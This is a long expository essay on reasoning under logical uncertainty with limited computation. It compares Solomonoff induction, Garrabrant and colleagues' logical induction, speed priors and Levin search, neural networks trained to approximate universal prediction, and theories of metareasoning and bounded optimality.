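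A probability for the program's output would let her make a provisional update. If she thinks a 1 and a 0 are equally likely, the bit favors neither account, and both stay at 1/2. If nine out of ten similar programs have printed a 1 at this point, she might put the probability of a 1 at 90%, which raises the probability of the program account to 9/14, or about 64%. When the computation finishes, she changes that to 2/3 if the output is a 1 or to 0 if it is a 0, without having observed anything new.

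Something similar happens in science. Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for a shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about and that Newton's equations do not explain. His theory became much more credible, even though the data were old. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, because an ideal Bayesian would have considered every theory and its predictions from the start, so Einstein's result would not have changed her mind. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors solve the problem only in a weak sense. The inductors keep finding new patterns in old data, but they do this by going through every efficient pattern-detecting method in turn, which is a poor account of how anyone invents a theory.

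### Why a different prior does not remove the difficulty

Solomonoff's predictor M has unlimited time to run every program, so the year-long wait doesn't affect it. A different prior doesn't help a reasoner who has to wait. Another choice of universal machine might give the program account initial odds of 3 to 1 instead of even odds, but after seeing the 1, she still doesn't know whether to multiply those odds by 2 or by 0.

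Demski and Garrabrant use a character called Alexei, who is playing a video game, to illustrate what Solomonoff's theory assumes. Alexei can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game it is, but he knows how each one would respond to any button he presses. Demski and Garrabrant present AIXI, the agent that Hutter built on Solomonoff induction, as a good mathematical model of Alexei. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world and can't store a detailed model of it, let alone run one.

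Demski and Garrabrant argue that Bayesian learning can't be extended to mathematics by assigning prior probabilities to mathematical claims and updating on every proof, except perhaps in a restricted domain with a carefully chosen prior. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable set of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory such as arithmetic. A computable prior therefore contains no fully correct hypothesis, and its probabilities swing wildly as it takes in more theorems. A logical inductor avoids these swings because its probabilities converge.

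The argument is weaker against a predictor that considers only hypotheses it has the computing resources to run in time, which excludes the year-long program. However, an agent following this rule would sometimes have to exclude a hypothesis it knew to be true, as Emmy would if she had somehow learned the exact physics of her world.

### Starting from an ideal that nobody could run

LIA is far too slow to use, which makes it an odd answer to a problem about limited computation. MIRI's researchers defend it as part of a general method of first solving a problem without limiting the computing power available. *MIRI's Approach* asks how one would program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows, and more computing power would not help. The essay distinguishes problems we could solve by brute force, which still need a practical method, from problems we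 could not solve even by brute force. MIRI chose to work on the second kind. *Unbounded analysis* argues that people who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are confused about what a solution would have to do.

The standard example is chess. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) recalls an 1836 essay in which Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must be a hoax. Poe reasoned that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. The Turk was a hoax, but Poe was wrong that a machine couldn't play chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations. The full tree is too large for any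 real computer to search, but it showed what practical heuristics were supposed to approximate. MIRI counts 46 years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, which used heuristics and approximations to beat the world champion.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an argument between a theorist and a programmer. The programmer objects that nobody could ever run the theorist's model. The theorist replies that it is meant to explain something that will also matter in programs people can run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist but warn that whatever makes a model intractable can also make it too unlike the thing it is supposed to explain. They think this has happened with AIXI, which is much bigger than the world it has to learn about. A critic could say the same of LIA, which needs vastly more computation than any trader it defeats.

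The closest precedent to logical induction is Solomonoff's theory. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its basic recipe as commonplace in statistics and machine learning: consult a set of experts, reward accurate predictions and penalise complexity. A weather service would follow this recipe if it averaged ten forecasting models and gave the most weight to simple ones with good records. Methods that combine predictors this way are called ensemble methods, and they often perform well. The resemblance doesn't prove that their developers got the idea from Solomonoff. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that in many cases the application came before the theory, but they claim that certain theoretical insights should come first when mistakes could kill people.

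### A matching recipe for computations

Garrabrant and colleagues regard a similar recipe for logical uncertainty as a key application of their work. Its experts are traders, which look for mistakes in the combined opinion and do not have to make predictions of their own. The two theories otherwise have much the same structure.

| | Solomonoff induction | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| What is predicted | The next bit in a sequence of observations | The truth of every sentence in a formal language, including sentences about what programs output |
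| What is fed in | The bits observed so far | A growing list of proved sentences from the deductive process |
| Who the experts are | All programs, with shorter ones weighted more heavily | All polynomial-time traders, which LIA weights by their place on a list and by their budgets |
| How they are rewarded | Programs that fit the data gain in relative weight as the others drop out | Traders make money from bad prices, and LIA's budgets cap their losses |
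| What is guaranteed | In any computable environment, a total expected error limited by the environment's complexity | No efficient trader can exploit the prices, which converge, become coherent and learn efficiently computable patterns |
| What can be computed | Only a series of guesses that approaches the right prediction, with no way to know how close it is | Every price on every day, but far too slowly for practical use |

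LIA, like Solomonoff's predictor, starts with very little information. It treats the basic sentences of arithmetic as numbered labels. On a given day, the deductive process might output that number 92305 or number 19666 is true and that number 8517 is false. From such outputs alone, LIA develops accurate beliefs about arithmetic, and it would do the same for set theory if connected to a program that proves theorems in set theory. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how Solomonoff's predictor infers its environment from a string of 0s and 1s.

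M's total error has a finite bound, but Garrabrant and colleagues concede that no one can compute how long LIA's prices will take to become accurate.

By 2016, ensemble methods had a record of practical use, but nobody had tested a practical version of logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an experiment in which researchers would pick a limited domain and a collection of very fast traders, then search for nearly stable prices with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. They could then see whether the prices came to follow logical patterns. Until such an experiment succeeds, the comparison with Solomonoff induction shows only that an ideal can be related to useful methods even if nobody can use the ideal itself.

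### From an ideal to a reliable system

The final step of the argument is about trust in finished systems. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the danger of relying on tests with an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, was used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The design worked in the laboratory but would have failed in a room without computers. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that people need to know exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve and why they should expect it to solve it.

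An ideal defines the problem that a practical system should solve. MIRI suggests that researchers could have gone quite far with neural networks without probability theory. But they would have lacked the idea of a prior, and so could not have checked for priors of zero, which mark things that a system can never learn. Garrabrant and colleagues mention auto-encoding variational Bayes, a 2013 method that trains neural networks to approximate Bayesian inference. Because Bayesian inference is well understood, researchers know what the networks should approximate. They have had no comparable standard for systems that reason about the behaviour of programs or about their own beliefs, because probability theory assumes logical omniscience and self-reference causes problems in formal logic.

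Critch's slides for Garrabrant and colleagues present logical induction as a candidate for the missing ingredient. To reason about a highly capable AI before it exists, one can assume that it roughly follows rational choice theory when choosing actions and probability theory when updating beliefs. The slides show only question marks for the theory of how it computes those updates with limited resources. They also list results from economics and game theory, including Nash equilibrium and the value of information, that assume logically omniscient agents. According to the slides, a theory of logical induction could extend these results to agents with limited computation. Another version of the slides by Garrabrant and colleagues suggests only that such models could help these fields ask more questions about artificial agents.

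The diamond problem in MIRI's essay suggests a further reason to doubt that Solomonoff's theory leads to agents that people can understand. Each of its hypotheses is a program that the predictor runs without looking inside. This is enough for an agent whose goal is a high score, because the program can print the score. But an agent whose goal is to produce diamond has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, and an arbitrary program doesn't label which of its parts represent them. Logical induction doesn't obviously help, because its traders are arbitrary programs too, and someone would still have to write the sentence that defines how much diamond a possible future contains.

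### A partial solution and the stronger claim

Garrabrant and colleagues called logical induction a "partial solution" to the problem of logical uncertainty and a first step towards models of agents that reason about themselves with limited powers of deduction. They did not claim to have found the one thing that practical agents lack, and they said that logical inductors are not intended for practical use. Three years later, Demski and Garrabrant described the theory as "an early attempt" at an analogue of Solomonoff induction that covers mathematical uncertainty.

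The best evidence that logical induction solves part of the problem is how LIA performs against 17 requirements that Garrabrant and colleagues collected from earlier work on good reasoning. They designed LIA to meet only two of these, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, then proved that it also meets formal versions of ten others, including coherence in the limit, calibration and trust in its own future beliefs. They compare this result with the Dutch book argument for the laws of probability. They accept that readers may dispute how well LIA meets some requirements, since several guarantees hold only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly.

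LIA fails three of the other five requirements. One, from Haim Gaifman, is that a reasoner should approach certainty in a general law as it sees more of the law's instances, up to all of them. No computable method that is coherent in the limit can always do this. Hutter and colleagues argued for Gaifman's requirement in 2013, but the probabilities they proposed have no computable approximation. LIA also runs inefficiently and cannot direct its effort towards the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how well LIA meets the last two requirements, which concern old evidence and questions about impossible situations, such as what would follow if a proved theorem were false.

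Meeting twelve requirements is good evidence that the criterion describes part of good reasoning, but not that practical agents lack this part in particular or that they can't acquire it without a theory. MIRI has made stronger claims elsewhere. The 2015 abstract says that a better theory "is needed" to build highly reliable reasoners, and Critch says in his slides for Garrabrant and colleagues that other approaches to AI alignment must eventually address logical uncertainty "implicitly or explicitly".

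Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four arguments for this kind of research, and note that its supporters have not always been clear about which they are making. The most modest is that the research improves our understanding of some topics that matter for AI safety. The second is that nobody can make advanced AI safe while remaining so confused about what agents are. The third, which is more demanding, is that safety requires a theory precise enough to build at least one safe system from the ground up. The most demanding is that safety requires a theory that can predict the behaviour of any AI system, including one whose internal workings nobody understands. The theorems about logical induction directly support the modest argument. The other three also need the premise that AI cannot be made safe without the theory, and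 no theorem about traders and prices can establish that premise.

MIRI's own research plans also support the view that reasoning about computations is one of several missing ingredients, rather than *the* missing ingredient. Soares and Fallenstein list logical uncertainty as one of four topics in the design of reliable agents, alongside realistic models of the world, decision theory, and how to reason about agents more intelligent than oneself. Demski and Garrabrant add further open problems, such as how to move between detailed and simplified models of the same world. The word "implicitly" in Critch's slides weakens the claim further, because it allows that engineers could build a system that handles logical uncertainty well without a theory of how it does so. The argument for logical induction would then rest on its last step, the claim that people need the theory to understand such a system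 and rely on it.

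## The case that Solomonoff induction with a limit on computation is enough

On one view, an agent with limited computation can use Solomonoff induction to reason about computations it can't finish, provided that the programs in the theory have a time limit or a penalty for running time. This view rejects the assumption, made in the argument for logical induction, that such an agent needs a new theory. It also holds that the usual contrast between uncomputable Solomonoff induction and computable logical induction is misleading, because only the version of logical induction being compared has a limit on computation.

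### Moving the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues' LIA is computable because its traders must run in polynomial time, which lets TradingFirm cut off any program that runs too long. Without a time limit on traders, every computable market could be exploited by some trader.

To see why, take the earlier example of a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, and suppose a market prices a new sentence of this kind each day. If the market is computable, a trader with no time limit can simulate it to learn the day's price in advance, and therefore whether the sentence is true. The trader buys one share if the price will be below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, making at least 50 cents on every sentence. The ban on abrupt trades doesn't prevent this, because the trader's program chooses whether to buy or sell before writing out the strategy, and the strategy is a fixed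 order for one share. If the trader also limits how many of its bets are waiting for a proof, it exploits the market. A market that no computable trader can exploit must therefore be uncomputable, as M is.

Limiting the programs in Solomonoff induction makes it computable. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of M that includes only programs of at most L bits, runs each for at most s steps and stops its output at n symbols. There are about two million programs of at most 20 bits, and running each for 1,000 steps takes about two billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. As the three limits grow, the values approach those of M.

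AIXItl, the bounded version of Hutter's agent, applies the same idea to actions. With a length limit of l bits and a time limit t, it takes roughly 2^l times t steps to make each decision, so doubling t or adding one bit to l doubles the computation.

A method can therefore be computable and still predict poorly. Manfred (2015), in *Limited agents need approximate induction*, imagines running a capped search on the largest supercomputer to predict the stock market from 50 years of prices. The search would find nothing useful, because programs that reproduce all the prices exactly and also predict well are so rare that it would run out of time before reaching one. The choice of limits also matters, because different computable approximations to M need not converge on the same predictions, however much data they are given.

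### Levin search

A fixed cap on the number of steps excludes a program that needs even one more, however good its predictions. Leonid Levin instead penalized programs for running time. A program's penalty is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes to print the data, so doubling the running time adds as much to the penalty as one more bit of length.

Levin search tries programs in order of their length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of their running time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes it as a series of phases. In phase i, the computer runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, where l(p) is the program's length. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs and halves the time for each, so the computer spends equal time on each length within a phase.

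Suppose that two programs print the same data. One has 20 bits and takes 2^30 steps (about a billion), and the other has 35 bits and takes 2^10 steps (about a thousand). The weights in M depend only on length, so the first program gets 2^15 times the weight of the second. Levin's measure is 20 + 30 = 50 for the first and 35 + 10 = 45 for the second, so it ranks the longer program ahead. The longer program gets the 2^10 steps it needs in phase 45. The shorter program gets only 2^25 steps in that phase, 1/32 of what it needs, and finishes in phase 50.

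The search is slow. Finding a program that runs in about a millionth of a second takes 45 phases, which total about 3 × 10^15 steps, or 36 days at a billion steps a second. Reaching phase 50 takes about three and a half years at the same speed.

### Speed priors

Levin search finds one program, whereas a predictor in Solomonoff's style averages over all those that fit. Filan and colleagues define a prior that does this with Levin's cost in place of length. The probability of a string x is

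the sum of 2^−l(p) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. They call it a speed prior, a name that Jürgen Schmidhuber had given to a similar proposal in 2002. Under this prior, the 35-bit program has 32 times the weight of the 20-bit one.

In M, the odds between two programs that both fit the data never change. Under a speed prior they can, because one program may slow down more than the other as the data grow. Suppose a 20-bit program takes n³ steps to print the first n bits, and a 35-bit program takes n² steps. The odds start at 32,768 to 1 in favor of the shorter program, but they fall as 1/n, so the faster program overtakes it after 32,768 bits. More generally, if some program prints the data within a given time bound, the share of weight on programs whose running times grow faster than that bound shrinks to zero.

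Penalizing computation time weakens Solomonoff's guarantee only slightly, as long as the environment can be computed quickly. Suppose that a 20-bit program produces the data and takes n² steps to print n bits. Its weight in M is 2^−20, so M's total loss is at most 20 bits. Under Filan and colleagues' speed prior, its weight is 2^−20 divided by n², which limits the loss to 20 + 2 log₂ n bits, or about 40 bits for the first thousand observations and 60 for the first million. A predictor that always guesses the likelier symbol under this prior loses at least one bit whenever it is wrong, so it makes at most 40 mistakes in the first thousand guesses and 60 in the first million. M eventually stops making mistakes, while the speed prior may keep making them at an ever slower rate.

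Filan and colleagues also prove a version of this for random environments, provided that some program can estimate the environment's probabilities in polynomial time. Over n steps, the predictor makes at most on the order of √(n log n) more errors than someone who knows the true probabilities. The bound is much tighter if someone who knows those probabilities would make few errors.

Filan and colleagues also show that Schmidhuber's original prior in effect counts a program's length twice. The weight is about 2^−2l(p) / t(p, x), so the 20-bit program now gets 2^−(40 + 30) = 2^−70 and the 35-bit program gets 2^−(70 + 10) = 2^−80. This reverses the ranking again, putting the short, slow program ahead by 1,024 to 1. Counting length twice is also a problem for random sequences. A program that prints n particular coin flips needs about n bits to list them, so this prior gives the sequence a probability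 of around 2^−2n when the true probability is 2^−n. Filan and colleagues showed that Schmidhuber's prior makes few errors on deterministic sequences, but left open whether it predicts random ones well.

| | M | Filan and colleagues' speed prior | Schmidhuber's speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program p that takes t steps | 2^−l(p) | 2^−l(p) / t | About 2^−2l(p) / t |
| Odds between the two example programs | 32,768 to 1 for the short, slow one | 32 to 1 for the long, fast one | 1,024 to 1 for the short, slow one |
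| Errors on a deterministic sequence that takes polynomial time to compute | Finite in total | Grow at most like log n | Grow at most like log n |
| Time to approximate the probability of any n-bit string | Uncomputable to a known accuracy | At most doubly exponential in n | At most exponential in n |
| The same, if a polynomial-time program prints the sequence | Uncomputable to a known accuracy | At most exponential in n | At most polynomial in n |

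The two speed priors differ so much in computing time because of long programs that finish quickly. After k phases of Levin search, unfinished programs can contribute at most 2^−k to Schmidhuber's prior, so 20 phases reduce their contribution to less than one in a million. For Filan and colleagues' prior, the best bound they give on this contribution is 2/(k+1). Guaranteeing the same accuracy with that bound takes about two million phases, and each phase takes more than twice as long as the one before.

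No polynomial-time program can approximate either prior for every string, by the same argument that ruled out a computable rival to M. The sequence built to defeat such a program would itself take only polynomial time to compute, so the prior should predict it with few errors. Filan and colleagues note that M and the speed priors each predict some class of sequences well and therefore cannot belong to that class themselves. The same holds for logical inductors, because if a market's prices took only polynomial time to compute, an efficient trader could simulate them and profit from the self-referring sentences.

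A predictor can run in polynomial time if its user fixes in advance the limits on the environments it must learn. In 1989, Vladimir Vovk described one that learns every environment whose program stays within a chosen polynomial running time and a chosen, slowly growing length. It has no guarantee for an environment just beyond those limits. A speed prior covers every polynomial running time at once, but takes far longer to compute.

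### Networks trained to predict the output of programs

Another way to reduce the computation needed at prediction time is to do most of it beforehand. Suppose someone trains a neural network on sequences of flips from many coins with different biases, and scores it by the probability it gave to each flip. If all biases are equally common and a new coin shows seven heads in ten flips, the best possible prediction for the next flip is 8/12, or about 67% heads. Bayes' rule gives this answer, so a network that predicts as well as possible must give it too, even though nobody programmed the rule into it. If the sequences come from programs instead of coins, the corresponding ideal is Solomonoff's predictor.

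Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind. They wrote a small programming language with seven instructions and generated random programs in it. They ran each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They then trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, to predict these outputs one symbol at a time. Training used 64 million sequences, in batches of 128. They could also make interesting programs 137 times more common in the sample, and proved that the resulting mixture can remain universal after such a change.

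The exact Solomonoff predictions can't be computed, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, calculated from the length of the program behind each sequence. Every network had a loss below this limit, though none had seen the programs. The limit is loose, so the result does not show how close the networks came to the ideal. A separate test gives clearer evidence because it used data for which the optimal Bayesian predictor is known and computable. In these data, each symbol depends on a varying number of preceding ones. The largest transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, matched the optimal predictor, and so did the largest LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step.

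The results were weaker on data less like the training data. Transformers trained on random programs became only slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. When Grau-Moya and colleagues extended the test sequences from 256 to 1,024 symbols, the transformers predicted poorly, while the LSTMs did better. A predictor that had found the right program could have kept running it to predict the extra symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

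Later work has looked for the same ability in networks trained on ordinary data. It often measures prediction by compression, because a symbol that a predictor expects with probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), for instance, uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor, which is equivalent to Solomonoff's predictor. Large general-purpose models compress well, but they compress worse than standard compression programs once the model's own size is counted. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for smaller models that could compete, training transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw text, image or audio data. They found that small models could learn to handle several kinds of data, but generally did poorly on kinds missing from their training.

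*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a Google DeepMind review, makes the strongest claim for this approach. It suggests that large sequence models may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far. It also reports evidence against treating them as exact Bayesian reasoners. Falck and colleagues tested whether language models satisfy a condition that Bayesian predictions must meet when the order of the data doesn't matter. Roughly, a reasoner should not expect its own prediction to drift in a particular direction as more data arrive. They found systematic violations in the leading models they tested, which the review attributes to the gap between the ideal and a network of limited size.

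*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a more basic objection. A network can predict well by exploiting statistical regularities, so good prediction alone does not show that it weights programs by 2^−l(p). This is a fair criticism of the evidence from compression. It applies less to the networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on random programs, because their training data came from a bounded mixture of that kind, though even those networks match the mixture only as closely as their training allows.

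Li and Teng's bounds show that a nearly perfect approximation to the universal mixture can fail badly in rare environments, but they also show how more training data of the right kind can help. Suppose a family of tasks makes up a fraction λ of the training mixture and the network's total shortfall is η bits. The network's extra error on that family, compared with a predictor designed for it, is at most on the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ. If η is 0.01 bits, raising the family's share from one in a million to one in a hundred reduces the second term from 10,000 to 1.

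The same analysis makes the choice of universal machine more important. If switching machines changes the complexity of any environment by at most c bits, the switch multiplies η by 4^c in Li and Teng's bound on an approximate predictor's average error, which is a factor of about a trillion when c is 20. A trained network can therefore approximate one machine's mixture very closely and still have almost no useful guarantee for another's.

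### True hypotheses that are expensive to run

All of these methods either exclude slow programs or penalise them, but the laws of nature may be slow to simulate. The usual example is quantum mechanics. Known general methods for simulating it on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. Physicists still consider the theory very likely to be true, and the time needed to simulate it does not seem to affect their judgement. A time penalty lowers a hypothesis's probability for a reason unrelated to whether it is true.

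The size of the penalty depends on how the running time grows. Suppose a law takes 2^300 steps to predict each observation of a system of 300 particles. Under Levin's measure, its penalty is about 300 bits, plus a small amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. A 300-bit penalty means prior odds of about 10^90 to 1 against the law, but evidence can overcome it. Manfred gives a formula for the number of bits needed to correct an imperfect model by listing where it is wrong. If a model gets one bit in 128 wrong, correcting its predictions for about a million bits of data takes some 85,000 bits. A law that made no errors would need no corrections, which would easily outweigh its 300-bit penalty. If each new observation instead doubles the running time, the penalty grows by one bit per observation, and the resulting guarantee is no better than guessing by coin flips.

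Even in the favourable case, the law's advantage is only theoretical. A computer would have to run it for 2^300 steps to confirm that it fits the first observation, and Levin search would not reach it before phase 300.

The natural reply is that believing a law and simulating it are different tasks. An engineer can be confident of quantum mechanics while using a much simpler model to design a bridge. Manfred makes this distinction when he writes that an agent relying on a simplified model should still "believe in the laws of physics". He raises it as a problem for his own proposal, though, not as a defence of time penalties. In his proposal, an agent learns approximate models of its observations, but there is no account of how it would keep believing in laws that its best current model leaves out.

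The same problem limits the reply. In M and in the speed priors, a hypothesis keeps its weight only by outputting the right observations, so the mixture can't include a law that the agent believes but can't run. The agent could include such a law by estimating its predictions before calculating them, but that is reasoning under logical uncertainty. Defenders of bounded Solomonoff induction would then have to show that their predictor can learn to make such estimates. Manfred suggests that it might if it trained on mathematical problems and their solutions, and gives the example of the last digit of the 10^100th prime. Without finding the prime, a good method should give 1, 3, 7 and 9 a probability of one quarter each.

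## The case that neither theory addresses how to spend limited computation

Solomonoff induction and logical induction both supply probabilities, but neither includes a rule for choosing what to compute. Someone might reasonably give 1, 3, 7 and 9 a probability of one quarter each of being the last digit of the 10^100th prime. She may still have to decide whether to look for the prime, think about something else or act on what she already has. On a third view, a limited reasoner's main problem is metareasoning, which means deciding which computations are worth doing and when to stop.

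### Effort that follows a fixed schedule

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm, LIA, has this limitation. One requirement it fails, which they trace to Savage in 1967, is that a reasoner should be able to focus on the claims that matter for a decision and spend only enough effort to make the right decision clear. Their example is someone who wants LIA to concentrate on sentences that might prove or refute Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. There is no obvious way to make LIA do this. TradingFirm adds traders on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on which question the user wants answered.

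Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, in what they call pure speculation, that an inductor might still help another algorithm choose what to compute. A program working on Goldbach's conjecture could consult a partly trained inductor about which other mathematical facts are probably related, and work on those. It might sometimes decide that training the inductor further was the best use of its time.

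Solomonoff's predictor M is defined with unlimited computation time, so the question of how to allocate it doesn't arise. Related methods with bounded computation allocate their time by a fixed formula. AIXItl uses about the same amount of computation for every decision, whether the choice is between two identical doors or two medical treatments. Levin search divides its time among programs according to their lengths, regardless of what depends on the answer.

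### The value of a computation

In 1968, Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much each is expected to improve a decision. Good wanted to control the search in chess programs this way. Starting in the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea and tried it on the board game Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computations involved. When no computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop and act.

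Suppose a program is choosing between two actions and currently prefers the first. One more simulation has a 20% chance of changing its choice, and when that happens the new choice is better by 10 on average. The expected improvement is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the simulation uses computation worth 1, its net value is 1 and the program should run it. If it uses computation worth 3, its net value is −1 and the program should act immediately. In the other 80% of cases, the simulation has no benefit, even if it makes the program's estimates much more precise, because the program takes the same action it would have taken anyway.

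The verdict at a cost of 3 assumes that no further simulation could follow. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) call a rule that looks only one computation ahead "myopic" and note that it tends to stop too early, because changing a choice often takes several results. Suppose that only two favourable results in a row would change the program's mind, that each result has a one-half probability of being favourable, and that the gain would again be 10. One simulation alone can't change anything, so at a cost of 1 the myopic rule gives it a value of −1 and stops. A program that plans ahead runs the first simulation, and runs the second only if the first is favourable. Its average cost is 1.5 and its average gain is 2.5, for a net value of 1. Hay and colleagues also prove that the myopic rule never recommends a computation when the best policy would stop.

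Choosing which computations to run can be treated as a decision problem in its own right. At each point, the program can either run another computation or take the action that currently looks best. The best policy maximises the expected value of the final action minus a fixed penalty c for each computation. The expected number of computations under this policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. For example, if knowing everything relevant would improve the decision by 10 and c is 1, the best policy runs at most ten computations on average.

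On a particular occasion the program may run many more simulations. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Only the difference between the number of successes and the number of failures in simulations of the second action matters. If each simulation takes little enough computation, the program should continue while the two totals differ by no more than one. Whenever they are equal, the program faces the same choice as at the start, apart from the computation it has already used, so if a simulation was worth running then, another is worth running now. The program eventually stops with probability 1, but by then it may have used more computation than the decision was worth.

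The best computation also depends on what the other options are. Hay and colleagues give an example with three actions. A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and C has a known value. Both values of A are equally likely, as are both values of B, and for 0.2 the program can find out the exact value of either. The net values of checking each first, allowing for the best follow-up, are:

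| Value of C | Check A first | Check B first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.1375 | 0.2 |

When C is worth 0, the program should check A, which might be worth more than B's average of 1. When C is worth 1, it should check B, because it can fall back on C if B turns out to be worth less. The program's uncertainty about A and B is the same in both cases, so a reasoner can't choose what to compute by ranking questions by uncertainty alone and must also consider what she is deciding.

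The theory of metareasoning has had some practical success. Programs that play Go compare moves by simulating games, and a popular method called UCT chooses what to simulate with a rule designed for slot machines. Each trial of a bad option on a slot machine costs money, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so the rule simulates poor-looking moves too rarely. It also includes no criterion for when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues derived approximate rules from the theory and report that these did better than the slot-machine rules, in one-off decisions and in Go.

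Metareasoning does not replace a theory of logical uncertainty. The 20% in the first example is a probability for the result of a computation that the program hasn't run. Hay and colleagues assume such probabilities without explaining how to obtain them. This is a small problem for random simulations, because the program can estimate the probability from earlier runs. For a single fixed calculation, such as a distant digit of π, the reasoner needs to know which other calculations are similar enough to learn from. Logical induction is a theory of how to learn that, though a rough estimate of the probability will often be good enough to decide whether a calculation is worth running.

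### Judging the program that runs

Choosing which computation to run takes computation time too. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that working out the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem. A chess program that searched for the ideal order to examine moves in could run out of time before examining any. They propose judging the whole program by how well it does on a given machine, a standard known as bounded optimality.

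Let V(p, H, E) be the average score of program p when it runs on machine H in a set of environments E. A program is bounded-optimal if it has the highest V of all the programs H can run. The score reflects delays because the environment keeps changing while the program computes.

Russell and Subramanian contrast this with calculative rationality, the standard of eventually returning the choice that would have been best when deliberation began. A chess program can meet that standard and still take 10^50 times too long to choose a move. They also distinguish computable behaviour, which some program eventually produces, from feasible behaviour, which some program on the agent's machine produces in time. LIA's prices are computable, but no existing machine could compute them in time for a decision.

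Every machine with finite memory has a bounded-optimal program. A computer with 8 megabytes stores about 67 million bits, so it can hold at most about 2^67,000,000 programs. At least one of them must have the highest expected score in chess tournaments against human grandmasters. Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't say which one it is.

They can find the best program for a simpler task. An automatic mail sorter reads the address on each letter and must choose a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish. The sorter should use the 5-second procedure if letters arrive every 6 seconds, and the 7-second one if they arrive every 8 seconds.

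Now suppose that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes before the letter arrives only 30% of the time, so it earns 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure finishes half the time and earns 0.25. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one also earns 0.25, because the sorter often has an answer from the first procedure when the next letter interrupts the second. The sorter doesn't have to reason about time while it works, because its designer has already chosen the order. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, modelled on how computer scientists compare algorithms on large problems, and construct programs that meet it whatever form the time pressure takes.

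Bounded optimality does not require an agent's beliefs to meet any standard. Russell and Subramanian care mainly about what an agent does, and leave open whether it reasons at all. The best program for a given machine could have incoherent probabilities, or none. This is a strong objection to judging practical agents by their coherence or resistance to traders, since a logical inductor that missed every deadline would be useless for sorting mail.

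But the standard does little to help anyone understand the winning program. Russell and Subramanian cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department should choose its doctoral students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be "neither elegant nor illuminating". The designer must also specify the environments and their probabilities in advance, so they have to decide which prior to use, as in Solomonoff induction.

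### Guarantees with explicit limits

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher associated with MIRI, wants theorems about agents that learn their environments. In her learning-theoretic agenda, she starts from AIXI and tries to replace the features that no real agent could have. She wants to state how much computation an agent needs and how much it loses while learning.

Such guarantees usually bound the agent's regret, which is the difference between what the best policy for its environment would have earned and what the agent earned. If the best policy would earn 600 points in 1,000 rounds and the agent earns 575, its regret is 25. Suppose a theorem limits regret to the square root of the number of rounds. Regret is then at most about 32 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the limit on average regret per round falls from about 0.032 to 0.001. Such a bound applies at every finite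 time, unlike LIA's guarantees of accuracy.

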